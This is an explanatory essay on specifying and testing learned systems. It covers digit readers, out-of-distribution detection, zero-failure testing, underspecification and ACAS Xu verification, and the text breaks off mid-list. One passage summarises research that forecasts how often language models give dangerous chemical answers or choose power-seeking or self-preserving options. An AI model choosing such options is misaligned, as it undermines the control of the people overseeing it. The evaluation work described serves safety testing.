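# Specifying the inputs, outputs, boundaries and functions of AI systems before deployment

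## What a specification of a learned system contains

A specification of an AI system is its designers' statement, made before release, of the inputs the system takes, the outputs it returns, the boundary between it and its surroundings, and the function it serves. Engineers write specifications for most products. Stated limits let other people test a product, buy it for the right job and notice when someone uses it for the wrong one. Systems that learn from data need the same kind of specification, but it determines much less of what the system will do than it does for other products.

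A machine that reads handwritten digits is a small example with all four parts. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built such readers for American postal codes at the end of the 1980s, and banks later used a successor to read cheques. In the version most machine learning students meet first, the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and the output is one of ten digits. This version is usually trained on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

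| Part | What the designers state | For the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The format of the data and the kinds of content the system is for | A 28×28 grey image (784 brightness values) of one handwritten digit |
| Outputs | Everything the system can return, and what it means | One digit from 0 to 9, with a score for each |
| Boundary | Which parts count as the system and which as its surroundings | The network alone; or the network, the scanner and the software around it; or all of these and the sorting-office staff |
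| Function | What the system is for, for whom and in what setting | Reading postal codes on envelopes for a postal service |

How well a system must perform depends on its function. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, compares two uses of handwriting recognition. A wrong output matters little in a program that suggests how to complete a word, but much more in one that verifies signatures on contracts. The guideline also cites a German standardisation roadmap on machine translation, which scores output from 0 to 100 by its agreement with a human translation and recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. European law bases many of its AI rules on the specified function, which it calls the "intended purpose".

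### Admissible and intended input

A system's admissible inputs are all those it will accept and answer. For the digit reader, these are any 784 numbers in the right range. The intended inputs are the ones its designers built and tested it for, here pictures of a single handwritten digit, and they make up a tiny part of the admissible inputs. The network will also return a digit for a photograph of a cat shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, because it has the right format.

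The reason lies in the network's last step. It computes ten raw scores, Y₀ to Y₉, one for each digit, and turns them into shares with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(Yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Yₖ)

The ten shares always add up to 1, and there is no share for "none of these," so some digit gets the largest share even when the input isn't a digit. The exponential also magnifies modest leads, so a digit whose raw score is 5 points above each of the other nine gets a share of 94%.

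Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a digit reader on images that were not digits. The reader got only 1.69% of the MNIST test images wrong. On the non-digit images, the average probability it gave its chosen digit was 92% for letters in printed typefaces, 91% for one kind of random noise and 87% for shrunken black-and-white photographs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used an evolutionary search to find bad cases. Within 50 generations, the search produced images that no person would recognise as digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. These experiments are old and the networks were small. Better training can lower the scores, but a reader with ten possible outputs will still return one of the ten.

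The exact limits of intended input are also hard to specify. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) tested a digit classifier trained towards low confidence on anything other than a digit. Among handwritten letters, it was most confident about "i" and "l", which often look just like a 1. Its confidence was generally low for "o", which people often cannot tell from a zero, and surprisingly high for "y". Whether a vertical stroke is an intended input depends on whether the writer meant a 1 or a letter, and the pixels may not contain that information.

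Damaged digits raise a similar problem. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to describe an "application domain", the inputs they expect in operation and want the system to process correctly. They also ask for an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the system should still process inputs correctly. The disturbance might be how much of a person is hidden in pedestrian detection, or how smudged a digit is for the digit reader. (This boundary separates inputs and is unrelated to the system boundary in the table above.) For systems that work in the open world, they concede that a check of coverage can never be conclusive, and they ask for a process that logs new situations during operation. Unexpected inputs can occur even in a closed setting, since a person could end up on the conveyor belt that a machine is inspecting. Makers of automated vehicles specify comparable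 limits as an "operational design domain", the conditions under which the vehicle should work properly.

### Abstention

Abstention is an output that indicates the system has declined to answer. It gives the digit reader eleven possible outputs instead of ten, so its designers can require it to abstain when the input is a letter or a smear. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported an error rate of 1% on postal-code digits with about 9% of digits rejected. A postal service that used such a reader would need another way to read the rejected digits, so the specification should limit how often the system may abstain as well as how often it may be wrong.

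Designers can make the network refuse inputs that aren't digits by setting a threshold on the winning share. This works better than the 92% figure suggests, because real digits tend to score higher still. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared a random test digit with a random typeface letter, the digit had the higher score about 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even so, any threshold will let some letters through or turn away some good digits. Designers can also train the network on examples of what to refuse. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) added about 10,000 pictures of letters, in the same 28×28 format, to the training set under an extra label, "dustbin". These examples cover letters but not other images the network should refuse, such as cats.

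Confidence thresholds cannot exclude some invalid inputs. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) reports images that resembled no digit but received the highest level of confidence, so any threshold that excluded them would also exclude the digits. According to the paper, a classifier learns dividing lines between its classes, and its confidence grows with distance from the nearest line. An image unlike any training example can also lie far from every line and so receive high confidence.

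### Correct behaviour by example

For a program that checks postal codes typed on a keyboard, a programmer can write the rule: five characters, each from 0 to 9, otherwise show an error. Anyone who reads the rule can tell that an "S" will produce an error. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding rule for the pixels of a handwritten 7, so designers use machine learning instead.

The designers collect images and label each with the right answer. They choose the network's structure and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The network starts with random internal weights, and a training program adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. The designers therefore decide how the system learns, but what it learns follows from the data. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) observe in *From Silos to Systems* that developers have control over data and design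 choices "but not over what a model learns".

For MNIST, the exact statement of correct behaviour consists of 60,000 labelled pictures. For any other picture, correct behaviour is defined only by the phrase "reads handwritten digits" and the expectation that the network will extend the examples roughly as a person would. Many different rules fit the same examples, and training may find an odd one. Poretschkin and colleagues describe an image classifier that separated ships from other objects. An analysis of which pixels mattered showed that it relied on the pattern of waves, and that the ship played no decisive part. A test on photographs from the same source might well have missed the problem, since those ships would also have been on water. To correct it, the developers retrained the classifier on images with more varied waves.

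Examples also impose unwritten limits. The handwriting in MNIST comes from employees of the American Census Bureau and American high-school students. A postal service in a country where schools teach different numerals would depend on behaviour that these images may not specify.

### Where the system ends

Rismani and colleagues adapt a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to machine learning, and its first step includes drawing the system boundary. They suggest choosing the boundary based on which parts the designers have some control over, how much the analyst knows about each part, and the goal that regulation or policy sets for the analysis. These considerations can conflict. For example, a regulator may care about misdirected mail, while the people who trained the network control only the network.

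With only the network inside the boundary, its error rate on a test set describes it well, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. This choice hides the rest of the machine. A scanner may produce faint images, and the software that cuts a postal code into single digits may cut in the wrong place and hand the network halves of two numerals, an unintended input that the product itself has made. It also hides how small rates add up. If each digit had an independent 9% chance of rejection, about 38% of five-digit codes would contain at least one rejected digit. (The true figure would probably be lower, because bad handwriting tends to spoil several digits of one code.)

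A boundary around the whole product includes these effects but leaves out the people who use it. A medical case from Rismani and colleagues shows most clearly what this can miss. Dutch developers were designing a model to warn clinicians that a premature baby may be about to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinician makes the final decision. The model could pass an audit of its accuracy, and a baby could still die because a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it. If the hospital required physicians to use the alert, the model would in effect constrain the decision it was meant to support. These failures come from an analysis on paper rather than a recorded accident, but they are plausible, and measuring the model alone would not reveal them.

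Including users in the system boundary has a drawback, because the wider the boundary, the more the designers have to make statements about things they do not control. When the same researchers studied text-to-image platforms, they found that a boundary such as "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and publishing one particular output, a storyboard for a video. They could then examine controls such as the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish, but the analysis left out every other use of the platform.

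### Failure, hazard and harm

A system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes this definition from an international engineering standard. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. For example, the digit reader fails if it returns 1 for a 7, and returning 1 when the top stroke of a 7 is faint is a failure mode. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not the system meets its specification.

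A system can create a hazard without failing, because only the definition of failure depends on the specification. Suppose a postal service in Canada, where postal codes mix letters and digits, installs the digit reader, and it reads an "S" as a 5. The specification covers only digits, so on a strict reading the network has not failed, even though the letter goes to the wrong town.

Khlaaf builds on this gap to argue more broadly that a system can cause harm by doing exactly what the people commissioning it wanted. System requirements express what those people want, while safety concerns harm to others. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car is required to position itself in the right lane for an approaching turn. It could satisfy that requirement by swerving across in front of other traffic. The matching safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if this would make any other road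 user travelling at legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A digit reader could likewise cause harm without making an error, for instance if the authorities used it to keep a record of who writes to whom.

In a sense, the distinction disappears once someone adds the safety requirement to the specification, since the car then has two requirements to meet. But someone has to think of the safety requirement first, and asking customers what they want is a poor way to find it. Khlaaf argues that safety requirements come from a separate risk assessment, which starts from possible harms, and that even a well-intentioned specification needs one. The argument is directed at AI researchers who equate safety with a system meeting its designers' intent, but it applies to any specification, including a thorough one.

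### How developers record specifications

Most developers record these statements, if at all, in short documents that accompany the release. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its origin and intended use. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced at Google in 2019, describes a trained model's purpose, test performance and limitations. Some large developers also publish system cards, which cover the combination of models and software behind a product. Choosing between a model card and a system card therefore partly means choosing which components to include within the system's boundary.

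Popular models are much better documented than most. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, had no model card, and fewer than 15% reported accuracy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. About 75% had fields on safety, and 21% had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Among these models, the number of downloads did not predict how thorough the documentation was.

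Developers often leave out information about a system's limits. In a sample of 100 cards from the same repository, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the model's architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90%, but out-of-scope uses in only about 60%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model, lists limitations, safety information and responsible use among the major gaps.

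Even these figures probably overstate how informative the documents are, because a filled field may contain very little. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, and a card can contain those words with little detail about safety. They report that safety sections frequently rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and omit the failure modes that developers observed and how they tested for them.

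## Why testing covers so little of an open-ended input space

The digit reader takes in 784 brightness values, each from 0 to 255, so it produces an output for any of 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of exactly 100 tokens. A machine that had tested a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

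Nearly all possible images are grey noise and most possible messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Engineers can check every point on a grid of inputs only when a system takes in a few numbers, as some collision avoidance systems for aircraft do. For other systems, they test a tiny sample and have to argue from the results how the system will behave on the remaining inputs.

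### Proof for all inputs

Programmers can prove some programs correct for every input, even when the input space is huge. Sorting programs, for example, accept lists of any length. Insertion sort, a simple method, takes each item in turn and puts it in its place among the items already sorted. A single item is always in order, and if the first k items are in order, putting the next one after everything smaller and before everything larger leaves k + 1 items in order. This proves that the method works for lists of every length, without testing any of them. Computer scientists have also proved much bigger programs correct. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, comes with a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original.

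These proofs need a rule that fixes the right output for every input. For sorting, the rule is that the output must contain the same items as the input, with none larger than the one after it. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call such a specification "deductively defined". The digit reader has only labelled examples, which they would call an inductively defined specification. A trained network is also an exact formula, and mathematicians can prove things about it, but they have no separate formula for the right answer to compare it with.

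Engineers can prove narrower properties without that second formula, for instance that changing the pixels by less than a set amount never changes the answer. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these methods cover only very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a complete proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product or environment may differ from that description.

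### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its uses. A randomly chosen test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. Testers who want 95% confidence reject every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

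(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a service used 10 million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To lower that upper limit to 10 failures a day, testers would need 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is easy for a misread digit and much harder for a page of medical advice.

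The bound does not depend on the size of the input space. The same 3,000 tests give the same bound whether the system accepts ten possible inputs or 10⁵⁰⁰, which is why sampling works at all. However, the tests must be independent and drawn at random from the distribution of use. Scans of one person's handwriting are not independent, so 3,000 of them count for much less than scans from 3,000 people. Random draws from the distribution of use ensure that each kind of input turns up in the tests about as often as it will in operation.

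The second condition is easy to break without noticing. If the tests leave out a kind of input that makes up 2% of real use, the service could fail on every such input and still pass every test. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes 2% plus 0.1% of the remainder, or about 2.1%, so the service could fail 210,000 times a day after the same 3,000 clean tests. Running more tests of the same kind would barely lower the bound, because they would leave out the same inputs.

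A postal service can draw its tests at random from the envelopes that pass through its own scanners. The developer of a system with no stated users or purpose has no such source before release. It can still collect 3,000 inputs and test the system on them, but the 0.1% figure then applies only to that collection and gives no information about the system in operation. Some developers later test on real conversations, which at least reflect past use. The difficulty is older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

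### Failures too rare to test for

Some products need failure rates so low that even testing with perfect sampling can't confirm them. For passenger aircraft, engineers most often quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. In a calculation by Littlewood and Strigini, that rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

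Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA how long it would take to confirm a rate of this order. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with the same small probability p, the chance of at least one failure by time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−Kpt)

One example is a flight control program that reads ten inputs a second and is allowed at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its failure probability per input must then be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

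Testing still takes too long if we extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard curve to the debugging records of six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. If a system needs only one input a day in operation and testers can run ten a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months, but tests of flight control can't be sped up this way.

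Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. They calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of a second thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of a million more.

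An observer can have good reasons to start with more confidence, such as the developers' strong record or a design that differs only slightly from a trusted one. Littlewood and Strigini find that such reasons add little. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all ten of its past uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or 92%. Some software was already extremely reliable when they wrote. American telephone switches had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from the operating records of very many switches, which a new product does not have.

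Cars need less extreme reliability, and there are far more miles to learn from. In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to automated vehicles. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. For comparison, Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015.

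The same formulas give much smaller test sizes for common failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles without an injury would be enough to test the injury rate, since injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. A postal service that accepts 1% of digits being misread could test its digit reader in an afternoon with a few thousand random envelopes. Testing doesn't work when a failure must be very rare, because it is very harmful or because the system has very many uses.

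### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually hold out a random part of their data, train on the rest and report accuracy on the held-out part. This satisfies both conditions of the rule of three, but only for data distributed like the data they collected. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how far a good held-out score determines a model's behaviour on other data.

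They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. Then they tested all the copies on degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

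| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Such a procedure picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the held-out score doesn't show how differently the others would behave on other inputs. For example, copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on held-out photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the held-out photographs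 and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

An underspecified training procedure can produce a good model on one run and a worse one on the next, from the same data. The ship classifier that relied on waves had a different problem. Its photographs were misleading, so training on them again would probably have produced the same fault.

The researchers repeated the exercise with ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. When the researchers tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data, accuracy varied more between copies than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, though a statistical test suggested that the small number did not explain the difference. Two of the copies also gave similarly trustworthy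 probabilities on every familiar camera, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one.

The table also shows that the seed was the smaller problem. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and the choice of seed moved the result by only a few points around a low average. Testing any one copy on such images would have revealed the main problem. The held-out score barely predicted which copies would do best on other kinds of images, so a developer who keeps the top scorer gains almost nothing there. D'Amour and colleagues recommend separate tests for each behaviour that an application requires, such as working with a new camera. This is sound advice, but the designers must first list those behaviours, which is again a problem of specification.

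### How much is still to come

Developers can estimate how often new kinds of input will appear, even though they cannot list those kinds in advance. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N inputs have arrived and N₁ of them are each the only example of their kind so far, the chance that the next input will be of a new kind is about N₁ / N.

In a hypothetical example, a city council opens a text service and its staff sort the first 10,000 messages by subject. Missed rubbish collections and parking permits come up hundreds of times. Another 120 subjects, such as a swarm of bees in a letterbox, come up exactly once. The Good–Turing method divides 120 by 10,000 to estimate that about 1.2% of the next messages will be on subjects the staff have never seen.

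This works because a message's subject is missing from the other 9,999 messages only if it occurs once in the pile, which is true of exactly 120 of the 10,000 messages. A message picked at random therefore has a 1.2% chance of having a subject that none of the others share, and the chance is nearly the same for the next message to arrive.

If the council tests its system only on subjects that have already occurred, the 1.2% replaces the missing 2% in the earlier calculation. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 1.3%. It may well be lower, since a good language model often handles new subjects correctly.

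The estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the messages. If every differently worded message counts as its own kind, N₁ equals N and the estimate is 100%. If all messages count as "text", it is practically zero. Both figures are valid, but a sorting is of little use to a tester unless it follows differences in how the system behaves, and nobody knows those differences in advance. The estimate also assumes that new messages come from the same source as the old ones. The National Academies describe many uses of machine learning as "open worlds", in which new vehicles, objects or diseases keep appearing even while the system operates within its stated conditions. They conclude that a safety-critical system there must detect what is new, and that its developers must keep collecting data and retraining it.

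### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

A system that reliably abstained on unfamiliar inputs would make the gaps in testing much less dangerous. The confidence thresholds and the "dustbin" label described earlier are attempts at this. Researchers call the task out-of-distribution detection because the unfamiliar inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when any method could be guaranteed to succeed at it.

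Fang and colleagues define what it means for detecting unfamiliar inputs to be learnable across a family of possible situations. Each situation has one source of familiar inputs and one source of unfamiliar ones, and the algorithm trains only on the familiar inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm can, in every situation in the family, get arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of classifier allows, given enough training examples. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the family contains all situations.

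The obstacle is that digits and letters can look the same. A vertical stroke, for example, could be a 1 or an "l". A digit reader makes fewer errors by accepting such strokes if nearly all those that reach it are digits, and by abstaining if nearly all are letters. The best policy therefore depends on how often letters arrive, and a training set of digits contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues showed that the problem often remains even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they found that detection of unfamiliar inputs is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

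The theorem's result is favorable here in theory because the digit images are finite in number, but a crude method shows how little this may help in practice. A digit reader could accept only images identical to one in its training set and abstain on all others. It would never accept a letter, provided that no letter looks exactly like a digit, and with enough examples it would also stop refusing digits. In the worst case, though, it would need on the order of 10¹⁸⁸⁸ examples, the number of possible images.

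A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to another common measure, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Both versions also show that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

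Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for weaker but still potentially useful guarantees. They let the required number of training examples vary with the situation, whereas a stricter definition requires one number that is enough for every situation. Even under the weaker definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection does become learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from all familiar ones. The algorithm can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

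It is reasonable to assume a minimum distance between digits and photographs of cats, but not between the digit 1 and the letter "l". Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because those tests have convenient properties. The theorems also concern the worst case. Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence threshold is useful even though no theorem guarantees how well it will perform on characters from a new alphabet.

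Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Most detectors use a classifier that developers trained for another purpose. They measure either how unsure the classifier is between its known classes, or how far an input's features (the network's internal description of it) lie from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity indicates whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a classifier may be unsure whether a blurred digit is a 4 or a 9 even if its training data included many similar digits.

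In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Training never required the network to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A standard detector of unfamiliar inputs, using those features, ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the known classes about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

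They also tried to find out how well any detector of this type could do. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Using only the most informative features for a given unfamiliar collection improved a standard detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in a test with one of the networks, features chosen for one collection made the detector worse on others. A developer would have to know the unfamiliar inputs beforehand to choose the right features. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and an added "unseen" class do not remove the difficulty.

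### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three uses only whether the system passed each test. Researchers can learn more than that from a language model because it chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to predict failures that have not yet occurred in any test. The work came mainly from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

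They first define a behaviour to look for, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Each query then has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. A thousand tests may all come out clean and still differ greatly in p, and the highest values indicate how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

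which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that for large n the scores often fall on a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. The exponent of ten has shrunk from −6 to −4, or to two thirds of its size. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer learns that some untested queries would probably succeed about once in 60 tries,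 although the best query in the test needed thousands.

Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If n users each send one query, and query i has probability pᵢ of eliciting the harmful answer, the chance that at least one user receives it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million probability, that chance is about 63%.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Claude models from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler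 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether some query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The method also worked on questions without hostile intent. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those companies give a model when they build a product on it. They forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question under the worst set. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

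This method improves on the rule of three because testers can use a thousand clean tests to estimate failure rates below 0.3%. It requires a second assumption, that the line stays straight beyond the data, which the experiments support only up to a point. The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test sets, while they estimate that deployed models receive billions of queries a day. They expect the line to hold further out, but checking that directly would cost too much, which is why a forecast is needed.

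Jones and colleagues still rely on the first assumption, that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. They suggest drawing tests from past use or from a limited trial release, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. Their method also requires developers to define a behaviour before measuring how likely it is. A developer can forecast how often queries like last month's will yield a recipe for chlorine gas, but cannot forecast a harm that nobody has thought to define.

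## Aircraft collision avoidance: seven numbers in, five advisories out

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near, ACAS Xu advises the drone to turn or carry on. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS, which large commercial aircraft must carry today. An early neural-network version of ACAS Xu is about as completely specified as a learned system can be. Its designers stated every input and output, and a lookup table gives the right answer at each point on a grid of situations.

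The seven inputs describe a single encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took the input ranges from the designers' training data.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −180° to 180° |
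| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | One of the five outputs |

The five outputs are "clear of conflict", which lets the drone carry on, and four turns. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5° per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3° per second.

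Most images that the digit reader accepts are not digits, but nearly every combination of numbers within these ranges describes an encounter that could happen. A program can also recognise an input outside the ranges by comparing numbers, without having to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like. (It would not notice a faulty sensor that reports a wrong but plausible distance.)

### A table too big for the aircraft

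The right advisory for each situation comes from a mathematical model of encounters called a Markov decision process. The model gives the probability of each next situation for each advisory, and it assigns penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer works backwards through the model to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and it stores a score for every advisory at every grid point. The digit reader's designers had no such rule to compare their network with.

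The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned its grid by a factor of about 180. Aircraft computers must pass strict certification and tend to have little memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, then later replaced it with 45 smaller networks to make each lookup faster. They trained one network for each combination of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each of the five possible advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. Each has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. Together,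 the 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes.

This compression removed the table's main advantage, which is that an engineer can look up any entry. The networks only approximate those entries, and they also produce outputs for all the points in between. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite set of tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

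### From a sentence to a proof

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a way to prove statements about such networks for whole regions of inputs. One of their statements was that the networks never return "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. To make this precise, they defined a region:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
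- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead.
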